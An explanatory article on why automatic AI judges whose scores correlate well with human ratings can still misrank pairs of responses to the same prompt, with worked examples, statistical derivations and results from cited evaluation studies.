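# Why AI judges that match human ratings can still misrank pairs of responses

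## What does it mean for a judge to match human ratings, and to rank a pair correctly?

An automatic judge is a program that scores or compares the responses of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use judges because having people read thousands of responses is slow and expensive. Before using a judge, researchers usually check it against human ratings on a smaller sample. They may measure how close the judge's score for each response is to a person's score, or they may test whether the judge ranks two responses to the same request in the order people prefer. A judge can do well on either check and badly on the other.

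A prompt is the text that a user sends to a language model. One prompt can have many responses, either from several models or from one model answering several times (models pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt comes out differently). Two kinds of AI judge evaluate these responses. An LLM judge is a large language model with an instruction such as "rate this answer from 1 to 10". A reward model is trained on human preferences to give each response a single number, higher for responses that people would like better. Researchers compare the judge's output with a reference label, the rating or preference they treat as correct. This label can come from a person or from another model, as in *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), which tests a small judge against labels from GPT-5, a stronger model.

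### Ratings and comparisons

Labels have two common formats, and *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same responses. For an absolute rating, the annotator scores one response on its own, from 1 to 7 in that paper. For a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or marks them equal. Ratings carry more information, but people find them hard to give for open-ended requests, such as the paper's example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. It is easier to say which of two such poems is better, but that doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad.

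Any two ratings imply a comparison. If response A has a 5 and response B has a 4, A ranks higher. Sood writes this as a margin, D = S(A) − S(B), where S is the score. A wins if the margin is positive, B wins if it is negative, and they tie if it is zero. The comparison doesn't determine the ratings, since "A beat B" fits a 9 against an 8 as well as a 3 against a 2.

Both formats are much older than language models. In *Methods For Measuring Attitudes*, a 1932 review, Droba distinguished an "absolute" method, in which people judge each item on its own, from paired comparisons. He traced the absolute method to Francis Galton and the paired one to Gustav Fechner, two nineteenth-century pioneers of psychological measurement. He also complained that the step from "All" to "Most" on a rating scale may not be as large as the step from "Most" to "Many", which is still a problem today. In the same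 year, the psychologist Rensis Likert published the five-option format now named after him, and many LLM judges still use a scale of 1 to 5.

The theory of comparisons starts with Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which considers an observer who compares things like handwriting specimens or children's drawings, with no "equal" verdicts allowed. The same observer, shown the same two specimens again, will sometimes reverse the verdict. Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens are. He assumed that each specimen has a typical perceived quality, and that the observer's impression varies around it from one occasion to the next. The more often one specimen wins, the further apart the two are. In his simplest case, where the impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the distance is 1.41 times x, where x is the winning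 share converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. A specimen that wins 84% of the time has x = 1, so it is 1.41 units above the other.

The version in use today comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where people have no natural measuring scale and tire quickly if they must sample many things at once. In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a positive worth πᵢ, and

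P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four variants of a product. The fitted worths of the second and third variants are 0.52 and 0.23, so the model gives the second a 69% chance of winning against the third. Tasters chose the second in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73%. Nobody compared the third variant with the fourth, whose worth is 0.14, but the model still gives the third about a 62% chance of winning.

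Taking logarithms, λ = log π, turns the formula into one that depends only on a difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that Thurstone's model has the same form with a bell curve in place of this one, and that the fitted results are usually very similar. It credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first version of the Bradley-Terry model, which he devised for chess in the 1920s.

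Reward models commonly use this formula, with λ replaced by the model's score for a response to a given prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people preferred score higher. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that such scores are fixed only up to a constant, so adding 10 to all of them leaves every predicted preference the same. A reward score of 4 therefore does not mean "4 out of 5". Reward models can also be trained on ratings, and Bansal and colleagues built one of each type. They trained one to reproduce ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, by minimising the squared error. They trained the other on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, after dropping the pairs that annotators called equal.

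### The measures, on one small example

Suppose people and a judge both rate six responses from 1 to 10, two for each of three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Human rating of A | Human rating of B | Judge rating of A | Judge rating of B | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a short letter | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | wrong |
| Summarise a contract | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | wrong |
| Solve a logic puzzle | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | right |

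Write h for a human rating, j for the judge's rating of the same response and N for the number of responses. The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |j − h|.

The judge is off by one point on four responses and exact on two, so its average error is 4/6, or 0.67 points on a ten-point scale. Most people would call that close. In a real study, Bansal and colleagues compared the average rating of three human annotators with the ratings of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a scale of 1 to 7. The model was off by 0.9 points on average, and a fourth human annotator was off by 1.08.

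Pearson correlation measures how well the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. With h̄ and j̄ for the two averages,

r = Σ (h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √( Σ (h − h̄)² · Σ (j − j̄)² ).

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. In the example, both averages are 5.5, the top of the fraction is 35.5 and the bottom is 37.5, so r = 0.95. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change r, so a judge that scored every response exactly two points too low would have a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 2.

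Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. When no scores tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a response's rank in the human list and its rank in the judge's list. Four responses are one place out, which gives 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Kendall's tau also uses only order, but it works by counting pairs:

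τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Six responses make 15 pairs. The judge agrees with people on 13 and disagrees on 2, so τ = 11/15 = 0.73. (A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.)

By the usual standards, this is an excellent judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of medical uses, found 13 studies that reported a correlation between judge and expert scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, so the invented judge's correlation would be the highest.

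Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the reference label. Here, each pair is the two responses to one prompt. The judge gets one of the three pairs right, while a coin toss would get half right on average. The correlations can still be high because 12 of the 15 pairs behind Kendall's tau compare responses to different prompts, and the judge orders all 12 correctly by scoring the translations above the puzzle answers. The healthcare review describes correlation as showing whether a judge preserves the relative ordering of expert scores. It does show this for the whole pool of responses, but not necessarily for two responses to the same prompt.

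Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of agreement. The pooled correlation, which he calls global, is the ordinary correlation over all responses to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation is calculated the same way, but after subtracting each prompt's average from its ratings, separately for people and the judge. In the example, every rating is half a point above or below its prompt's average, and the correlation falls from 0.95 pooled to −0.33 within prompts.

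A pairwise accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs went into it. Most of Sood's pairs (111,400) come from matching 480 labelled responses with one another regardless of prompt, while a separate, cleaner test has only 49 pairs that share a prompt. The treatment of ties also matters, since a researcher can count a tied pair as half right, leave it out or settle it at random. Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side said "equal". GPT-3.5-Turbo then had 60.5% agreement with the majority verdict of three annotators, and a fourth annotator had 62.7%. Neither figure should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because there were three possible verdicts and partial credit.

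A judge can also rank every pair correctly but match the human ratings poorly. A judge that gives 5 to the better response and 4 to the worse one on every prompt in the table has a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Its pooled correlation with the human ratings is 0.20 and its mean absolute error is 2.33 points, because it rates a good translation no higher than a poor attempt at the puzzle.

### Three uses of a judge

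Which judge is better depends on the job. Sometimes a developer wants to pass or fail a single response, for example to stop a chatbot from sending an unsafe answer. There is no other response to compare it with, so the level of the score has to be right. Sood, who otherwise favours comparisons, grants that they are not enough for safety thresholds. Mean absolute error and the share of pass or fail verdicts that match human ones are both relevant to this use. Correlation alone is not enough, because it does not detect offsets in the scores. The judge in the table agrees with people on all six responses when the pass mark is 7 but gets both contract summaries wrong when it is 6, so the errors that matter are the ones near the threshold.

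A second use is to choose among responses to one prompt. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Only order within the prompt matters here, and pairwise accuracy and within-prompt correlation both measure it. Landesberg argues for looking at the choice itself as well. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best response. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

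recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks).

In the table, the judge picks responses that people rated 8, 5 and 3, an average of 5.33. Random choice would average 5.5 and perfect choice 6, so recovery is −33%, and the developer would do better choosing at random. Recovery and pairwise accuracy can differ because misranking responses below the top one doesn't change which response the judge picks. Landesberg imagines four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that put the first on top and reversed the other three would rank three of the six pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 50%, but its recovery would be 100%.

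People also use judges to rank whole models, by average score or by win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's response beats the other's. Mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out in these rankings. Suppose model X wrote response A to the first and third prompts and response B to the second, and model Y wrote the rest. People give X an average of 5.67 and Y an average of 5.33, and the judge gives the same averages even though it reverses two pairs. If X had written all three A responses, people would have put X ahead by 6 to 5, but the judge would have put Y ahead by 5.67 to 5.33. The direct test for this use is whether the judge ranks the models in the same order as people do. Landesberg accepts that pooled measures can be appropriate for ranking models, but the example suggests some caution, because the pooled correlation is 0.95 in both cases, while the judge's ranking depends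 on whether its mistakes favour one model.

### Separate tests for separate skills

Benchmarks, the standard test sets for judges, usually test ratings and comparisons on different data. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broader evaluations, following what they describe as the traditional baselines. They scored judges by accuracy on ten sets of pairs, including RewardBench (2,984 pairs) and JudgeBench (620), and by Pearson correlation on five sets of single ratings, including FLASK and BiGGen Bench. The reference labels came from people in some sets and from GPT-4 in others.

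Only MT-Bench and UltraFeedback are on both lists. MT-Bench supplies 890 pairs to one and 320 ratings to the other. For UltraFeedback's single ratings, Girrbach and colleagues kept only the rejected response from each pair, because the full set of scores bunched at the top of the scale. That is sensible for a correlation test, but it removes the preferred response, which is needed to check whether a judge ranks the pair correctly. So when a judge has a high average correlation on one list and a mediocre average accuracy on the other, the difference may come partly from the judge and partly from the prompts, the responses or the people who labelled them.

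## How can ratings be nearly right and the order within a pair still be wrong?

A judge's rating can differ from the human rating by an amount that looks small on the scale but is larger than the difference between the two responses' human ratings. A simple model of the judge's errors shows how often this will happen. Splitting the pooled correlation into two parts shows how much of the correlation comes from differences between prompts. Figures without a named source are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

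### Small errors and smaller gaps

Suppose that a judge's rating j of a response has four parts:

j = h + c + u + e.

Here h is the human rating and c is a bias shared by all responses. The prompt-level error u is the same for all responses to one prompt but differs between prompts. For example, a judge might be too generous to poems. The response-level error e varies between responses. We assume that e follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s and is independent across responses.

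Now take two responses to the same prompt, where people rate A above B by a quality gap d. The judge's ratings differ by

j_A − j_B = d + e_A − e_B.

Both c and u have cancelled, because they are the same in the two ratings. The judge ranks the pair correctly if the difference is positive. Variances of independent errors add, so e_A − e_B has a standard deviation of s√2, and

P(correct order) = Φ(d / (s√2)),

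where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is Thurstone's simplest case run backwards, from the distance to the share of wins.

Consider a judge on a scale of 1 to 5 with s = 0.5 and no other error. Its mean absolute error is s√(2/π), or about 0.40 points, which most developers would find acceptable. It ranks 92% of pairs correctly when the gap is a full point, but only 61% when the gap is 0.2. (Gaps of 0.2 arise when the human rating is an average over five annotators.)

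| s | Mean absolute error | Correct at gap 0.2 | Correct at gap 0.5 | Correct at gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 71% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 61% | 76% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 56% | 64% | 76% |

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the gap d to the error s, so halving s helps as much as doubling d. For 90% accuracy, d has to be about 1.8 times s.

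Conversely, a judge with s = 0.1 that rates everything 1.5 points too low ranks 92% of pairs correctly at a gap of 0.2, although its mean absolute error of 1.5 points would make it useless for applying a pass mark. Two judges can even have the same mean absolute error and very different accuracy, because that measure includes both errors that cancel within a pair and errors that don't. A third judge with s = 0.1 and a prompt-level error with a standard deviation of 0.49 has a total error standard deviation of 0.5, so its mean absolute error is 0.40, like that of the first judge. At a gap of 0.2, the first judge ranks 61% of pairs correctly and the third ranks 92%.

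In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) demonstrated the cancellation on machine translation. They took human scores for several translations of each source segment (a sentence or paragraph) and, for each segment, added the same random amount to the scores of all its translations. This lowered the pooled correlation with the original scores but did not change the measures that compare only translations of the same segment.

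The same property is useful for estimating how much better one system is than another. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a few human scores with many automatic ones, and uses the human scores to correct the automatic estimate. The savings depend on the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, taken on the same inputs, so a constant bias or a different scale does no harm. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human annotation saved is roughly the square of this correlation. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore save about half, even if the judge scored every response 1.5 points too low.

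If the judge compresses the scale, so that a one-point gap between human ratings becomes an average gap of only b points between its own ratings, then bd replaces d in the formula. Landesberg estimated b for GPT-5 when it scored each response on its own, and found b = 0.18 among responses to the same prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.10 between two reference labels went with an average difference of only 0.018 between the judge's scores, so very little noise is enough to make such a judge rank a close pair wrongly.

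Real judges follow the main prediction, that accuracy rises with the gap. When GPT-5 compared responses directly in Landesberg's tests, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran each comparison repeatedly. The two responses to a question got similar ratings, with average gaps of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale. When the same models had to pick a winner, their choices often flipped between runs on questions where the gap was near zero. The formula predicts this for d close to 0, but the check is indirect because these gaps are between the judge's own ratings.

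Much of this "noise" is probably error that the judge repeats each time it rates the same response, such as a consistent bias toward a certain style. If the errors were random from one run to the next, averaging five ratings of each response would divide s by √5, and the first judge's accuracy at a gap of 0.2 would rise from 61% to 74%. When Landesberg averaged five scores on 500 prompts, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The formula still applies to repeated errors if they vary independently between responses, but averaging repeated ratings will not remove them.

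### Differences between prompts can dominate the correlation

The pooled correlation that many validation studies report depends heavily on how much the scores vary between prompts.

Write each score as its prompt's average plus a deviation from that average. The deviations sum to zero within every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the averages, and the covariance of judge and reference splits into two parts. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

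r_pooled = r_between √(B_j B_h) + r_within √(W_j W_h).

Here r_between is the correlation between the judge's and the reference's prompt averages. B is the share of the variance between prompts and W = 1 − B is the share within them, with subscript j for the judge and h for the reference. In the invented ratings of the letter, the contract and the puzzle, the prompt averages were 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5 for both people and the judge, and 96% of the variance in each set of ratings was between prompts. The pooled correlation is then 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−0.33) = 0.95, so the judge's poor ordering within prompts barely lowers it.

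Landesberg published the figures needed to do the same for GPT-5. Between-prompt differences made up 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The pooled correlation was 0.471 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.267. The weight on the within-prompt term is √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22, so this term contributes 0.267 × 0.22, or about 0.06, to the pooled correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompt averages. If the judge lost all ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt, and nothing else changed, its pooled correlation would still be 0.41, and perfecting that ability would raise it only to 0.63.

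Pooled correlation, like Kendall's tau in the small example, mostly compares responses to different prompts. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that the correlation between two lists of scores equals the correlation between all the pairwise differences in those lists. Landesberg's data has 5,000 prompts with four responses each, which makes almost 200 million pairs of responses. Only 30,000 of those pairs, or 0.015%, share a prompt.

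In the extreme case, a judge would give every response the average reference rating for its prompt. Its scores would vary only between prompts, and its average for each prompt would be exactly right. With Landesberg's reference labels, its pooled correlation would be √0.81 = 0.9, nearly twice that of GPT-5. But it would give both responses in every pair the same score, so choosing by its scores would be the same as choosing at random.

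Translation researchers have built working versions of this judge, which they call sentinels. One sentinel takes only the source text as input and another takes only a reference translation, so neither has access to the translation it scores. Both learned from past human ratings which texts tend to get good translations. DiIanni and Deutsch report that, on the English–German data from a 2024 contest for automatic translation metrics, the two sentinels had pooled correlations of 0.26 and 0.25 with the human scores, ranking 13th and 15th of 26 entries. BLEU, a long-established measure of word overlap with a reference translation, had a correlation of 0.15.

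A real metric can have the same problem. In the 2023 English–German data, the metric prismSrc had a pooled correlation of 0.43 with human scores. When DiIanni and Deutsch used only the differences between translations of the same segment, the correlation was −0.14.

### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

It isn't obvious how many pairs a judge gets wrong at a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. If the judge's scores and the reference scores jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, there is an exact answer:

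P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. To derive it, take a random pair and compute two differences, one between the judge's scores and one between the reference scores. Both differences average zero, and their correlation is again r. The orders agree if both differences are positive or both are negative. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that two such variables are both below their averages as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result he traces to the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes in 1889. By symmetry both are above average equally often, and adding the two cases gives the formula. It also agrees with Meyer's formula for Kendall's tau, τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), because without ties pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2.

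| Correlation r | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.27 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.9 misranks about one pair in seven, and a judge with 0.7 misranks about one in four. The median correlation in the healthcare review was 0.69, so the typical judge there would misrank about a quarter of pairs even if its correlation within prompts were that high. When both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the r in the formula has to be the within-prompt correlation. The pooled correlation of 0.9 for the judge that only gives prompt averages would predict 86% accuracy, but that judge gives both responses in every pair the same score and so can't rank them.

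The formula also links correlation to the error model. If the human ratings of responses to one prompt vary with standard deviation q, then

r_within = q / √(q² + s²).

The first judge, with s = 0.5, ranks 85% of pairs correctly when the responses are diverse (q = 1), but only 65% when they are similar (q = 0.25). Its within-prompt correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.45, while its mean absolute error is 0.40 in both cases. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on both the judge and the set of responses, and a figure from one set may not hold for another.

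Landesberg derives a similar rule for best-of-n selection. Under the same assumptions, the expected share of the possible gain that a judge recovers equals the within-prompt correlation, r, for any n. The judge's top score is as many standard deviations above average as the best response's quality is, but only a fraction r of that lead is real quality and the rest is noise. By this rule, his judge should have recovered about 27% of the possible gain, and it recovered 21%.

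The result changes little under several departures from the assumptions. *Large Covariance Estimation through Elliptical Factor Models* (2015) gives the same relation for the elliptical family of distributions, which includes versions of the bell curve that produce extreme values much more often. The correlation may also differ between prompts. *Kendall Correlation Coefficient for non-Identically Distributed Variables* (2026) handles this by taking the arcsine of the average of the two observations' correlations. Two responses to the same prompt share a correlation, so each prompt has its own accuracy, and overall accuracy is the average across prompts. If r were 0 on half of the prompts and 0.9 on the other half, accuracy would average 68%, compared with 65% for a uniform correlation of 0.45.

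Ties cause larger errors in the formula's predictions, because it assumes there are none. For Landesberg's judge, the formula predicts 58.6% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 67.6% on pairs that neither the judge nor the reference tied, and 55.2% when each unresolved tie counted as half right. Accuracy on the untied pairs was higher than predicted, probably because those pairs tend to have larger gaps.

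Skewed scores are the other serious problem. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the 1-to-10 scores that several LLM judges gave to solutions of research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but two Qwen3 judges put most solutions near 10. When scores cluster like this, a few low values can determine the correlation while most pairs are tied or nearly tied.

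DiIanni and Deutsch give an extreme example, using translations in which human annotators had marked the errors. The annotators usually subtracted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a text that was not a translation at all. DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial judges that each counted only one type of error. The judge that detected only the 39 non-translations had a correlation of 0.46 with human score differences within segments. Its pairwise accuracy, counting a tie as correct when the human scores were also tied, was 43.1%, compared with 42.9% for a judge that gave every translation the same score. The judge that detected only the 1,884 punctuation errors, most of which subtracted very little from the human score, had a correlation of just 0.04 but an accuracy of 52.6%. Correlation gives most weight to the largest score differences, while pairwise accuracy weights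 all pairs equally.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

A developer who finds that a judge scores 1.5 points too low can add 1.5 to every score. For the judge with s = 0.1, this reduces the mean absolute error from 1.5 to 0.08. Its accuracy on pairs with a gap of 0.2 stays at 92%, because adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the difference between them.

The same holds for any strictly increasing function f, including one that stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If j_A is greater than j_B, then f(j_A) is greater than f(j_B), and if the two are equal, they stay equal. Applying f therefore cannot correct a wrong order or break a tie. Measures that use only order, such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation, also stay the same, although Pearson correlation and mean absolute error can improve.

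The improvement can be large even for a noisy judge with no bias. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's errors also have s = 1, with no prompt-level error. The mean absolute error is 0.80. Moving every score halfway towards the overall average reduces it to 0.56, because extreme scores from a noisy judge are usually too extreme. The judge's scores are now much closer to the human ratings, but it ranks every pair as it did before.

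Landesberg tested this on five judges with isotonic calibration, which fits the best function that never decreases. Such a function can have flat stretches, so it can create ties but can't reverse the order of a pair. Pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery in best-of-n selection fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A better match with human ratings after calibration is therefore not evidence of better ranking.

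An adjustment can change the order only if it uses something besides the score. Landesberg also tried a calibration that used response length. Pooled correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. He explains that length breaks ties, which helps selection mechanically, but does not break them according to quality.

Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the order of responses within any prompt, but it can greatly raise or lower the correlation with human ratings pooled across prompts. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine these constants, because it uses only the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

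### What one measure guarantees about the other

If a judge's rating equals the human rating for every response, it orders every pair as the human ratings do, ties included, though people comparing the two responses directly might still choose differently. If the judge's ratings are only close, it can reverse or tie two responses whose human ratings differ by d points, but only when the sizes of its two errors add up to at least d. So a judge that is never more than 0.4 points off correctly orders all pairs whose human ratings differ by more than 0.8, but it could get any pair with a smaller difference wrong. When people give whole-number ratings, any two different ratings are at least one point apart, so a judge whose errors are all below half a point correctly orders every pair that people rated differently.

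A small average error guarantees much less about order than a small maximum error. With two responses per prompt and gaps of at least d between their human ratings, the share of pairs that the judge reverses or ties can be as high as 2 × MAE / d, where MAE is the mean absolute error. For an MAE of 0.4 and gaps of one point, this is 80%. A judge could reach 80% by rating the better response half a point too low and the worse one half a point too high on 80% of prompts, and rating both exactly right on the rest. Independent random errors of the same average size would misorder only 8%. The share of misordered pairs therefore depends on how the two errors in each pair combine, which the average error doesn't show.

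For pooled correlation on its own there is no useful guarantee short of a perfect score. Landesberg proves that for any pooled correlation strictly between 0 and 1, and any two levels of recovery, one can construct two datasets that share the correlation and have those two recoveries. Knowing the variance shares restores a limit. Since r_between cannot exceed 1,

r_within ≥ (r_pooled − √(B_j B_h)) / √(W_j W_h).

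With the variance shares for GPT-5, the within-prompt correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if the pooled correlation exceeds 0.77, and even a pooled correlation of 0.9 guarantees a within-prompt correlation of only 0.57. If half of the variance in both sets of ratings lay between prompts, a pooled correlation above 0.5 would guarantee a positive within-prompt correlation. If all prompts had the same average, the two correlations would be identical.

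Conversely, perfect pairwise accuracy guarantees a positive within-prompt correlation, but the average error is limited only by the ends of the scale, and the pooled correlation can be negative. Suppose a judge had GPT-5's variance shares and a within-prompt correlation of 1, but its prompt averages had a correlation of −1 with the human ones. Its pooled correlation would be −0.55, and it would still pick the best response to every prompt.

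## How large is the gap in measured judges?

Three sets of measurements show how much a judge's agreement with human ratings can differ from its agreement on which of two responses is better. Landesberg's set is the largest, but its reference labels probably come from a language model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected labels from people in *Artificial Hivemind*, but for far fewer prompts. Sood argues the opposite, that judges are better at comparing responses than at rating them, but there is little evidence for this.

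### A GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Each prompt has four responses, all from models in Meta's open Llama family. Two come from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, the third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 read one response at a time and scored it from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, taking into account helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

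| Measure | GPT-5 judge | Random choice or scores | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b, averaged over prompts | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| Best response picked | 31.6% | 25% | 100% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 0% | 100% |

The judge's pooled correlation of 0.47 is modest, but many developers would accept it. Yet the judge picked the best of four responses less than a third of the time and recovered about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). With so many prompts, chance explains little of this shortfall.

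Another of his experiments lets us estimate what this means for quality. He replaced the judge with the reference labels on a random share of the prompts. The average quality of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.785 when the labels decided 10% of the prompts and 0.812 when they decided 50%. Extending this trend in a straight line gives about 0.78 for the judge alone and 0.85 for perfect choice. Since the judge recovered 21% of the possible gain over random choice, random choice would score about 0.76. The judge therefore gained about 0.02 out of a possible 0.09. Most of the responses were good, so even a perfect judge could not have gained much.

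One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the main one. When Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 40 prompts, again with four responses each and a separate rating for each response, it recovered 79.8% of the possible gain, 59 points more than in the main result. The small sample probably doesn't explain the difference, because the margin of error for 40 prompts is about 25 points either way if prompts vary as they do in the main test. Landesberg doesn't explain it. Something else probably differed, such as the responses or the reference labels, so GPT-5 may be a much better judge in some settings than the main result suggests.

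### Where the reference labels came from

The labels in this test are probably not human votes, even though the prompts come from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site compare two responses and don't score them, whereas every response in this test has its own score between 0 and 1. Landesberg describes these scores as stored labels from an earlier stage of his work and says he did not reconstruct any votes. In one passage he contrasts them with labels from a language model, as if they were human, but he does not state who or what produced them.

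The best clue is a public sample from the earlier project, Causal Judge Evaluation, which Sood reanalysed. It also uses Chatbot Arena prompts and has matching kinds of response, from a base model, a "clone" of it, a version with different instructions and a deliberately unhelpful version. According to the project's documentation, GPT-5 produced the sample's reference labels, and the judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model.

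The labels in the 5,000-prompt test may well come from GPT-5 too. If they do, the main result measures how consistent GPT-5's ratings are, and a correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low, though different instructions or settings might explain some of the disagreement. Because the labels may not be human, the test can't be treated as direct evidence of how well the judge matches people's ratings. Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ with any labels, but the size of the gap might be different with human ones.

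### Five judges and some smaller tests

Landesberg also gave five judges the same 500 prompts and compared their scores with the stored labels. A few scores were missing, so the comparison covers slightly fewer prompts for two judges.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Accuracy on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 77.7% | 47.7% |
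| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is lower than the pooled one for all five judges, by between 17% and 42%. The judges rank in almost the same order on both, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini change places. A developer who tested all five on the same responses and chose the one with the highest pooled correlation would have made the right choice. But Claude Sonnet 4 misses about half of the possible gain from picking responses, despite its pooled correlation of 0.59.

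Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the rule for best-of-n selection predicts. The largest difference is 6 points, for Claude Sonnet 4. That judge also has the highest accuracy on untied pairs, but GPT-5.2 recovers much more because it scores far fewer pairs as ties.

Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where he expects nearly 50% recovery. Three of the five judges reach this level. His thresholds are rough, however. He expects 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the GPT-5 judge in the main test had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

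GPT-5.2 is well ahead of the other four models. If the labels do come from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 might agree with them partly because the two models are closely related and judge responses similarly, although GPT-5 itself agreed with the labels much less. GPT-5.2 may also be a better judge. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Best-of-n selection often chooses among several responses from one model, which tend to be more alike than responses from different models. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B answered each prompt four times, GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, well above the main test's, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.29. The judge picked the best response 27.4% of the time and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain.

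With 24 prompts, the margin of error for recovery is probably about 30 percentage points either way, so the judge may have been somewhat useful. The same model recovered 43.6% on the 500 prompts and 26.2% in another test with 100 prompts. Even so, the pilot is a reason not to rely on a pooled correlation of 0.70.

Two more judges were compared with GPT-5.2's labels. GPT-5-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.84, a within-prompt correlation of 0.54 and a recovery of 52%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 0.49, 0.29 and 2%. Two judges with a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 therefore recovered almost nothing, so the rule linking correlation to recovery can fail.

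A test on mathematics avoids the doubts about the labels, because its reference label is whether the answer is correct. It has 512 problems with 32 attempted solutions each. Only 30% of the variance in these labels lies between problems, compared with 81% between prompts in the main test. The gap between the pooled correlation (0.38) and the correlation within problems (0.30) is smaller than in the main test, as splitting the correlation into two parts would predict. Recovery is still only 30%. A small gap doesn't mean that a judge is good at choosing, because both correlations can be low.

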